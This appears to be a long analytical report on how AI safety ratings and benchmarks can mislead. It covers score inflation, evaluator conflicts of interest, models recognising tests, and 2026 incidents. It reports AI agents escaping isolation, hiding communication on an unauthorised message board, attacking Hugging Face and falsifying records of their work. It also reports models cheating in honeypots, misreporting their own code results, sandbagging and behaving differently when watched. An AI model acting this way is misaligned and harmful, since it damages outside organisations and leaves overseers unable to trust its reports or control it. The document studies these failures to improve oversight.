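Most of the gain was specific to the test. Nobody had to cheat to produce it, and learning from real users' requests is a sensible way to build a chatbot. A company could do the same with published jailbreak questions, training a model to refuse those and close copies while leaving it vulnerable to attacks phrased differently.

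### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that avoids some of these problems. It covers 17 benchmarks, which the company's own researchers write and run. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it promises to publish every result.

Gray Swan's benchmark measures reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses this term for when a model in training converges on an unintended solution that still earns a high reward. Gray Swan looks for similar shortcuts in finished models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted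 a large file that another team was still using.

The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, the four open-weight models (which anyone can download) scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Capability alone is unlikely to explain this order, since Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which run only on their companies' servers, did worse than all the open-weight models.

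Small differences between the top scores mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The best of 27 tries is, on average, about two standard deviations better than the mean, which is roughly where a 95% interval ends. If that interval reflected only luck between runs, a developer that privately tested 27 equally good variants of such a model and published only the best result could expect to report a rate of about 1%, close to Astra's.

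The ranking of models also changes with the hazard. Another benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first. An attacker with 15 different attacks had a 2.3% chance of at least one succeeding against it, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A developer that did well on only one of these benchmarks could advertise that result and leave out the other.

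The number of attempts has a large effect on how alarming such a figure looks. Faisal describes the Nvidia model as failing in 94.3% of attempts, but the figure is the chance of at least one failure in 15. If the attacks succeeded independently, each would have a success rate p such that

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.943

which gives p ≈ 17%. Both numbers describe the same model. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan puts the chance of a break within one attempt at the top of its page, and that figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the same formula, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. Real attacks aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but Gray Swan did find that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

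### Gray Swan's ties to the companies it tests

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The next month he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can review OpenAI's launch decisions. OpenAI's newest model then came first in the reward-hacking test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the launch, quotes Kolter at length but gives only his titles at Gray Swan. So does iAfrica's English summary. His seat on OpenAI's board was worth mentioning even if he had since left it, because readers took the ranking as independent.

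Gray Swan also worked with Nvidia on 12 new safety benchmarks, which it announced alongside the tracker. Nvidia's models still did badly on both reward hacking and prompt injection, and Google came first on prompt injection. These results are some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favour its partners. They aren't conclusive, since a rater could be fair to one partner and generous to another, or could unknowingly favour a company when choosing scenarios.

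Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results. Faisal adds that the company has a written policy on conflicts of interest but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". This business gives Gray Swan a reason not to offend its customers, who could look for an evaluator that will rate them more favorably.

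Gray Swan has a commercial interest too, because it sells protected models and benefits when unprotected ones look bad. The day after the launch, it logged new prompt-injection results for the Nvidia model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is its own line of protected models, so this was apparently a demonstration of how its product improves a weak model.

### Making scores harder to game

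Keeping test questions private is the best defence against developers training on them, but the questions don't stay private for long. To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer could then store them and train on them before the next round. The evaluator can get the developer to promise to delete them, or can write new questions each time, which is expensive. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good. A reasonable compromise is to publish old questions once new ones have replaced them. None of this helps if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

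For the arena, Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. This would reduce the inflation in the example above from 21 points to 9, because the highest score among three equally good variants is still about 0.85 standard deviations too high. A company could also get around a limit on simultaneous tests by running nine rounds of three.

Their other main recommendation, a ban on withdrawing scores, closes that gap. If Meta had to publish all 27 results, readers could see the average and discount the top score accordingly. The ban costs almost nothing and leaves companies free to experiment. But it works only where somebody other than the developer runs the test, as in the arena, because no one else knows how many times a developer has run a public benchmark on its own computers.

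Gray Swan can keep its promise to publish every result because it runs the tests itself. But it doesn't report the same benchmarks for every model. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon's has 8, so comparisons between models are fair only on the benchmarks they share. The promise would also be more useful if it covered the private evaluations Gray Swan sells, where a customer may be able to withhold a bad result.

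An outside rerun on the public version of the model does the most to correct a lucky score. Luck doesn't carry over to a second test, so a score that was 21 points too high should fall by about that much. Outside testers can also catch special versions like Meta's and try the model without a helpful system prompt. Reruns are expensive, especially for tests that need human voters or skilled attackers, so it makes sense to rerun the results that a company advertises or uses to justify a release.

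If a model's TruthfulQA score rose because the model got smarter, rerunning the test would only confirm the score. To address this, Ren and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should also report its correlation with capability. This takes little work, and buyers would know that a high score might reflect capability. The figure would need regular updating, because a correlation measured on 2024 models may not hold for 2026 models.

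## Models that recognise a safety test

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the test's questions are private. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a safety rating wrong even if the developer and the evaluator both act honestly. When OpenAI compared a test with real use in November 2026, it found that its models had behaved worse in the test, although people mostly worry that a model will behave better than usual while being graded.

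### OpenAI's comparison of a test with real use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The study looks at how often they make the right decision when they meet a warning or restriction partway through a task, which might be a note in a shared folder asking people not to delete anything without permission.

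An OpenAI test of whether models respect warnings uses artificial situations. The researchers also used anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to find real decisions that depended on a similar distinction. They then compared each model's success rate in the test with its success rate in real use.

All six models in the study did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

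At least one model mistook almost a quarter of real situations for tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study in which all nine models also guessed "test" too often. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.95 at telling tests of agents from real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Mistaking real use for a test could matter to users, because a model may ignore a real warning if it thinks the warning is part of a test.

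### Guessing the purpose of the test

A model that recognises an alignment test may still not know how to pass it, because it can be wrong about what the evaluators want. OpenAI makes this point in its work on metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it.

In the test on warnings, the overall success rate was 46.1%. It was 61.3% when a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. These purposes call for opposite behaviour, because a model resists prompt injection by ignoring planted instructions, and a warning in a file can look a lot like one.

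These figures don't establish that wrong guesses caused the failures, because less convincing warnings could have led models both to suspect an attack and to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment varying what they told the agent. Telling it only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a false one substantially lowered it.

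So what a model believes about a test's purpose can change its behaviour. It is less certain that awareness alone has little effect, because the models had already recognised the test in most cases, so the extra sentence told them little new. Naming the purpose is also close to giving an instruction. An agent told that a test measures respect for warnings would probably respect them more even if it were not trying to pass.

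*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in another model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. Some evaluators now try to suppress evaluation awareness in general, which could raise or lower a score depending on which of these beliefs they remove.

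### Limits of the comparison

The researchers acknowledge that the matching is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in the Codex records, models would have done worse in the test even if they hadn't recognised it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this problem evaluation-deployment mismatch. A model can believe a test is real work and still behave differently in the real job, because the test didn't resemble the job closely enough.

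Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole difference either. If all attempts had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall success rate would have been 15.2 points higher. That would have closed the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. However, the models with the largest gaps guessed wrong most often, so they would have gained more than the average.

The result is convenient for OpenAI because it suggests customers get better behaviour than the test scores imply. It may well be correct, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison without access to the Codex records. OpenAI has acknowledged that outside researchers need evidence from real use and has suggested public conversations as a substitute, but these are probably a poor match for long programming tasks.

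### Claude Fable 5.2

An informal experiment published eight days after OpenAI's study found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Fable model in a honeypot, a task with an obvious shortcut that tempts the model to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

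| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator would find that Fable 5.1 cheated more than seven times as often as its successor with the line included, but less than twice as often without it. The newer model did better either way, but the line made the improvement look much larger.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little. But the line also hints at the test's purpose, because a benchmark of "agent behaviour" probably measures how an agent works as well as whether it reaches its target. The experiment may therefore be closer to the part of OpenAI's study where the researchers named the correct purpose.

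Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tried only one line, picked from earlier experiments as the most "telling". The honeypot was obvious and very unlike a model's usual tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often Fable 5.2 cheats in ordinary use. After another user commented, peralice became less sure of the original title, which called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", and changed it.

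Fable 5.2 had also looked honest on a benchmark that peralice's group was still developing. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But peralice read the transcripts more closely and found that Fable 5.2 had misreported some of the numbers in its own code, in ways that materially changed what its solutions did. It also cheated on a flawed task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark not designed as a trap. Peralice provisionally thinks the model lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, which would mean that much of its lead on honeypots comes from recognising them.

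Evidence that awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour goes back at least a year. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it.

### Chinese models

In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, published tests of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The lab used an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost zero to near the level of US models. *Chinese AI models are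 learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

These percentages measure recognition of a test, not how much that recognition changed the models' behaviour. DeepSeek's V4 Pro correctly wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional, but noticing this isn't the same as gaming the test. Clement Neo, the lab's founder, was more careful than the headlines and said that test results "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model in use.

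The rate also depends on how evaluators set up the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models in its survey almost never mentioned a test in such scenarios. Even in capable models, awareness disappeared when the researchers removed instructions about the model's thinking from the system prompt. Two labs could therefore report very different rates for the same model.

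Anthropic had already stopped trusting an expanded version of such a test for some of its own models. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explained that the model had often recognised the tests, so the results were unlikely to represent its behaviour in a real situation. The decision was reasonable and Anthropic explained it openly, but another developer could give the same reason to hide an embarrassing score. Developers could prevent this by publishing the results with a warning.

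### Awareness that models don't put into words

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counting explicit mentions may underestimate how often this happens. Anthropic found this with Mythos 5. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice.

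cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is an important gap. Readers know that awareness influenced the model in more than two-fifths of the audits, but they can't tell whether its safety results are too good or too bad.

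Evaluators also can't apply a standard correction, because the size of the effect varies by model. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which researchers told ten mostly older models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The rate at which a model followed a rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

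The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course. A developer that knows its model recognises tests and still advertises a test score without qualification is practising selective disclosure rather than making an honest mistake.

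### What a score can predict

A test score can still help rank models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. But that ranking is unreliable when scores are close. Suppose one model succeeds in 50% of test cases and another in 60%. If the first had the largest gap in OpenAI's study and the second had the smallest, their success rates in real use would be 87.4% and 70.2%, so the model with the lower test score would be safer.

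Scores are less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave, or for measuring progress between versions. Suppose a model guesses the wrong purpose in 30% of its attempts, its successor does so in only 10%, and the difference consists of right guesses. If the guesses cause the difference in success that OpenAI found, the score would rise by

0.20 × (61.3 − 22.8) = 7.7 percentage points

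even if the two models behaved identically with users. A developer could honestly report this as an improvement in safety and be wrong.

A model that recognises a safety test can look safer or less safe than it is, depending on what it takes to be the right answer. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt hinted that its behaviour mattered, so a test with that hint would make it look too safe. OpenAI's models often mistook a legitimate warning for an attack, so the test made them look less safe than they were. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a model could look too safe by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned a model might do this to improve its chances of release. Anthropic also considers the possibility that people could instruct a model to sandbag,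 and a developer that did so would be gaming the rating.

A test can also miss bad behaviour even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI let staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had observed, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

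More realistic tests reduce both problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes tests in which a new model continues real conversations. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these conversations as in real use. In 8 of 11 cases where the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

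The method is harder to apply to agents, because another model has to simulate their tools' responses, and inconsistencies can reveal that the setting is artificial. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also suggests limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. But a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next, so developers have to keep comparing their tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly. If it published the gap for each new model alongside the test score, readers could judge how far to trust the score.

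## What the ratings said before the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Raters had assessed both companies and several of their models that summer. The incidents contradict few of those ratings outright, mainly because the ratings covered so little of what went wrong.

| What was rated | When the evidence closed | What the rating claimed | What happened | Does the event contradict the claim? |
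|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in the AI Safety Index of July 7 | June 3 | First of nine companies in Risk Assessment, with a C+ | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13 | No, but it undermines what readers would infer from first place |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by OpenAI | Before public release on July 9 | High cybersecurity capability | The model took part in the attack | No, though the rating may have been too low |
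| OpenAI's internal research model | Unknown | OpenAI's account of the incident gives no level | The model drove most of the attack | There is no public claim to contradict |
| Claude Opus 5, by Anthropic | By July 24 | "Very low" alignment risk (the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions) | On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that other Claude models had breached three organisations | Not directly |
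| Claude Opus 5.5, by Anthropic | By release in September | "Low" risk | The rating came after both disclosures | No |

### OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents the company had tried to isolate found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to improve their test results. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

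The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. Most of what is known about the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

Four days before the attack began, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, crediting it with a broader set of evaluations and more varied work with outside testers. OpenAI's lead was small, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+.

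The age of the index's evidence, five weeks by then, explains little of the gap. The first message between agents dates from May 12, and agents had reached the internet without permission by May 26. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, before the institute's cut-off. Even if the institute had kept collecting evidence until the day it published, it would have found nothing without information from inside OpenAI, which didn't disclose its part in the attack until July 21.

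OpenAI led in Risk Assessment because it tested its models more for dangerous abilities, but this testing is itself risky. To measure a dangerous ability, a company has to let a model use it, often with some safeguards off. A company that runs more of these tests learns more about its models but also creates more opportunities for a test to go wrong. It can do well in Risk Assessment without containing its tests properly. The institute's advice that OpenAI assess risks before using its models internally came closer to identifying this problem than the grade did.

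### A High rating without matching precautions

OpenAI's own rating of GPT-5.6 Sol has held up better. The incident was strong evidence that OpenAI's models could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, which is enough for a High rating. Critics argued that the internal model should have been rated Critical, so if OpenAI was wrong, it probably rated the danger too low.

The failure was in how OpenAI used the rating. It ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to turn off refusals, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It now estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because it is based on the system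 OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the attack.

Staff also had chances to intervene. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on June 27, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. The responders also identified the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about, and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes this as a failure to act on warnings.

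OpenAI had rated one of the models as good at hacking but hadn't prepared for its models to hack their way out. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that results at one level, such as an agent in a laboratory, may not carry over to another, such as an agent working in an institution. Even a perfect measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have shown how an on-call engineer would respond to an alert.

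The internal model is a bigger gap, because public ratings mostly come after a release and OpenAI never meant to release it. Another unreleased OpenAI model also caused trouble that month. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that it had been told to keep its benchmark results private but got onto the internet and posted them publicly. A customer who checked the ratings of every OpenAI product would have learned nothing about either model.

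### Anthropic's three breaches

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. The models were working in test environments that another organisation had set up. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

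These breaches are weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents had to defeat controls to get out. A badly configured test can lead a model to attack a real target it thinks is part of the exercise. This happened in a separate OpenAI test with the security firm Irregular, where a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular later traced the incidents that its customers had made public to one fault in one test scenario. When the set-up is at fault, a breach is mostly evidence about the tester's procedures. Better evidence about the model would be how it behaves once it has reason to think a target is real.

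The three cases therefore don't refute the rating of Opus 5, which Anthropic hadn't named among the models involved. But Anthropic published the rating on July 24 and didn't disclose the cases until six days later. Someone deciding whether to trust the company's safety tests would have wanted to know about both at the same time. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic had already found the breaches when it published the rating. If it had, leaving them out would look like selective disclosure.

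### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic described a rising risk for months before it changed its rating from "very low" to "low". In February, it called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 put the risk at very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The wording Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5* again put the risk from Opus 5 at very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5.5 "low".

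The wording around the label was more informative than the label itself, and Anthropic deserves some credit for including it. But the company attached no number to "very low", so outsiders can't tell how close Opus 5 was to "low", or whether the change in September reflects a large increase in risk or a very small one.

Anthropic argued for Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, an earlier model that the company had already rated very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the new model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had used a similar argument for Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, says Anthropic prepared no new risk report for that model because it was no more advanced than Mythos Preview.

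This saves work and is reasonable if the earlier rating was sound, but if it was too optimistic, the ratings of later models will repeat the mistake. The critique questions whether the evidence justified "very low" for Opus 4.8, partly because the model recognised tests and very similar models graded its alignment. It doesn't argue that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

The cause of the September change therefore matters for older models too. If the rating changed only because Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5, the earlier "very low" rating doesn't need revising. If Anthropic had become less sure of its methods, the earlier ratings that relied on those methods were overconfident, and it should revise them.

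### Apollo's case against testing final checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and outside evaluators usually test the last one or one close to it. On September 29 Apollo Research argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had made a similar point in July, telling Axios that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

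The timing supports Apollo. The model that did most of the damage was never released, so outside testers who waited for a release would not have tested it. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Someone watching that run could have seen the behaviour increasing weeks before the attack.

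But the attack happened while OpenAI was testing the model, not training it. Testing did reveal the tendency, but Hugging Face was harmed in the process. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure when given the same kind of task. In principle, an evaluator could have run a similar evaluation on a late checkpoint before the attack, with better isolation.

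However, the evaluator would have needed unusual conditions to see this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many were unintentionally impossible. The agents also worked for a very long time and shared a service through which they could find one another. A tester who gave one agent a solvable problem would probably have seen nothing alarming. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can infer much from results about settings they did not test.

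Safeguards would have made the problem even harder to detect. OpenAI found that its customer-facing instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If a model did this in 5% of runs without them, an evaluator would need 14 runs for an even chance of seeing it at least once. At a hundredth of that rate, or 0.05%, the evaluator would need about 1,400 runs.

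Apollo's own theory also suggests that "could not" is too strong. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection in its final checkpoint only if it is both good at choosing when to misbehave and hard to understand from its reasoning. The agents at OpenAI often wrote plainly about what they were doing, and one called its attack "arguably unauthorized". The paper is about models with stable, ambitious goals, and these agents were mostly trying to pass a test, so the criterion doesn't strictly apply. But if even a scheming model is detectable when its reasoning is readable, these agents should have been easier to catch.

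The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. If models get better at falsifying records, evaluators will have more reason to examine the training process, where they may find signs that are gone by the time training ends.

Access to training would not have been enough either. OpenAI's staff had full access, noticed some of the behaviour in May, and still let the tests continue in June. An outsider with the same access would have helped only by recognising how serious the behaviour was and persuading somebody to stop the tests. Apollo's paper proposes reviewing how a developer responded to warning signs during training, which would probably have achieved more in this case than another set of test questions.

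Apollo had a commercial interest in the argument, since it announced in July that it intended to carry out such assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed Apollo up in November as one of four evaluators. The sequence of events still supports Apollo's main conclusion that tests just before release came too late and covered the wrong model, but not the broader idea that no test of a trained model could have exposed the danger.

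### What one incident proves

An unlikely event can happen even if the person who called it unlikely was right. Suppose "very low" means a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, and twenty models each have that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

so an incident somewhere would be unsurprising even if every rating were correct.

But an incident should still reduce confidence in the rating. Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that the risk for one model is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 20%. After an incident, the probability that the lower figure was right becomes

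(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

The observer now doubts a rating they had trusted, without any proof that it was wrong. This result depends on their starting assumptions, and someone who had never considered a risk as high as 20% would change their mind much less.

Whether a risk is low also depends on the number of runs. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs come to about one in 47,000. A company could truthfully call that risk very low for a single run, but it should expect about three more cases in another 141,000 runs at the same rate. Raters have to specify whether a rating covers one run, one model or a year of operation. They also have to specify the event, because a rating about catastrophe isn't wrong just because a model broke into a company and did limited harm.

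A year without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If twenty models went a year without an incident, the true annual risk for each could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. One year is therefore too short to confirm a claimed risk of 1%, and measuring the risk accurately would require more catastrophes than anyone would accept.

### How to score ratings against outcomes

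Forecasters have a standard way to check such claims once they have numbers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one rater gives each of twenty models a 1% chance of an incident, another gives each a 10% chance, and one incident occurs. The first rater's Brier score is 0.0491 and the second's is 0.0500, so the score barely separates the confident rater from the cautious one. A logarithmic score, which heavily penalises calling something nearly impossible when it happens, favours the cautious rater (0.215 against 0.240, where lower is better on both scores). This sample is too small to show which rater is better, so raters should agree on the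 scoring rule in advance.

A better record would include smaller events that happen more often, such as a model reaching the internet without permission during a test. An event that occurs in one run in a thousand would appear about 141 times in a review the size of Anthropic's, so a rater who predicted 20 or 500 would clearly be wrong. Bad forecasts of small events would be a strong reason to doubt the same rater's forecasts of catastrophes, though good ones wouldn't prove those forecasts reliable.

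For this to work, a developer would have to publish forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. For example, it might give a 2% chance that a named internal model will enter an outside organisation's systems without permission during the next six months of testing. It would need to state the model version, the safeguards in use, the expected number of runs and the date it stopped collecting evidence. It should also leave old forecasts in place when it issues new ones. SC Media suggests that evaluators keep a similar record of each test, including the configuration and who approved it, so they can identify every run a fault affected.

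Incidents are harder to record accurately because many go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached didn't know until Anthropic told them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in July that developers may lack the monitoring to catch their own models' misbehaviour. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face four days after Hugging Face announced a breach. In September six research groups found that the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents involving a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations.

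Scoring could also penalize companies that look for incidents and report them honestly. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 runs and found three breaches, while a company that reviewed none would report none and appear safer. It would be fairest for the same outside reviewer to examine a random sample of test runs from every developer, using the same definition of an incident. The number of runs reviewed should appear beside the number of incidents found, so that a company can't improve its record by not reviewing its runs.

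## Army readiness reports and mortgage credit ratings

AI ratings are too new to have much of a track record, but investigators have closely examined two older rating systems that went wrong. US Army commanders rate their own units' readiness, much as AI developers rate their own models. Credit rating agencies graded mortgage securities for the banks that sold them, and a bank that didn't like a grade could go to another agency. Army officers gave false reports mainly because they couldn't do everything their superiors demanded and couldn't admit it without serious consequences, while the agencies had an incentive to please the banks that paid them.

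### How the Army rates a unit

Under the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), commanders report every month on whether their units can do the job the Army designed them for. They start with four measurements:

| Area | What the unit measures |
|---|---|
| Personnel | Available soldiers as a share of those required, in total, by speciality and by senior rank |
| Equipment on hand | Whether essential equipment is in the unit's hands or available within 72 hours |
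| Equipment condition | Whether the critical equipment works |
| Training | The percentage of the unit's essential tasks that it has trained to standard |

Each area gets a level from 1 (best) to 4. The overall rating, called the C-level, starts at the worst of the four areas' levels, so a fully staffed battalion with working vehicles but very poor training starts at C-4.

A commander can't change any of the four measurements but can change the overall rating if it seems wrong. A battalion commander can move it one level without approval, and two levels with the approval of a colonel or an equivalent civilian. Only Army headquarters can approve a change of three. The badly trained battalion could therefore report C-3 on its commander's judgement, C-2 if a colonel agreed, and C-1 only with permission from headquarters. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022)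 has replaced this edition, so the limits may be different now.

This arrangement works well in that Army headquarters can see the measurements, the commander's judgement and the gap between them, and a bigger gap needs a more senior officer's approval. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can depart from the pass marks on its tests by any amount. The weakness of the Army's arrangement is that the approving officer is in the same chain of command, and a colonel's brigade looks better when its battalions do.

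Starting from the worst score also prevents a unit from offsetting a serious weakness with easy points elsewhere. If the Future of Life Institute graded companies this way, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. xAI couldn't raise its grade by filling in forms. But Meta and Mistral would get the same grade despite large differences between them, and a company with one F would have little reason to improve in any other domain.

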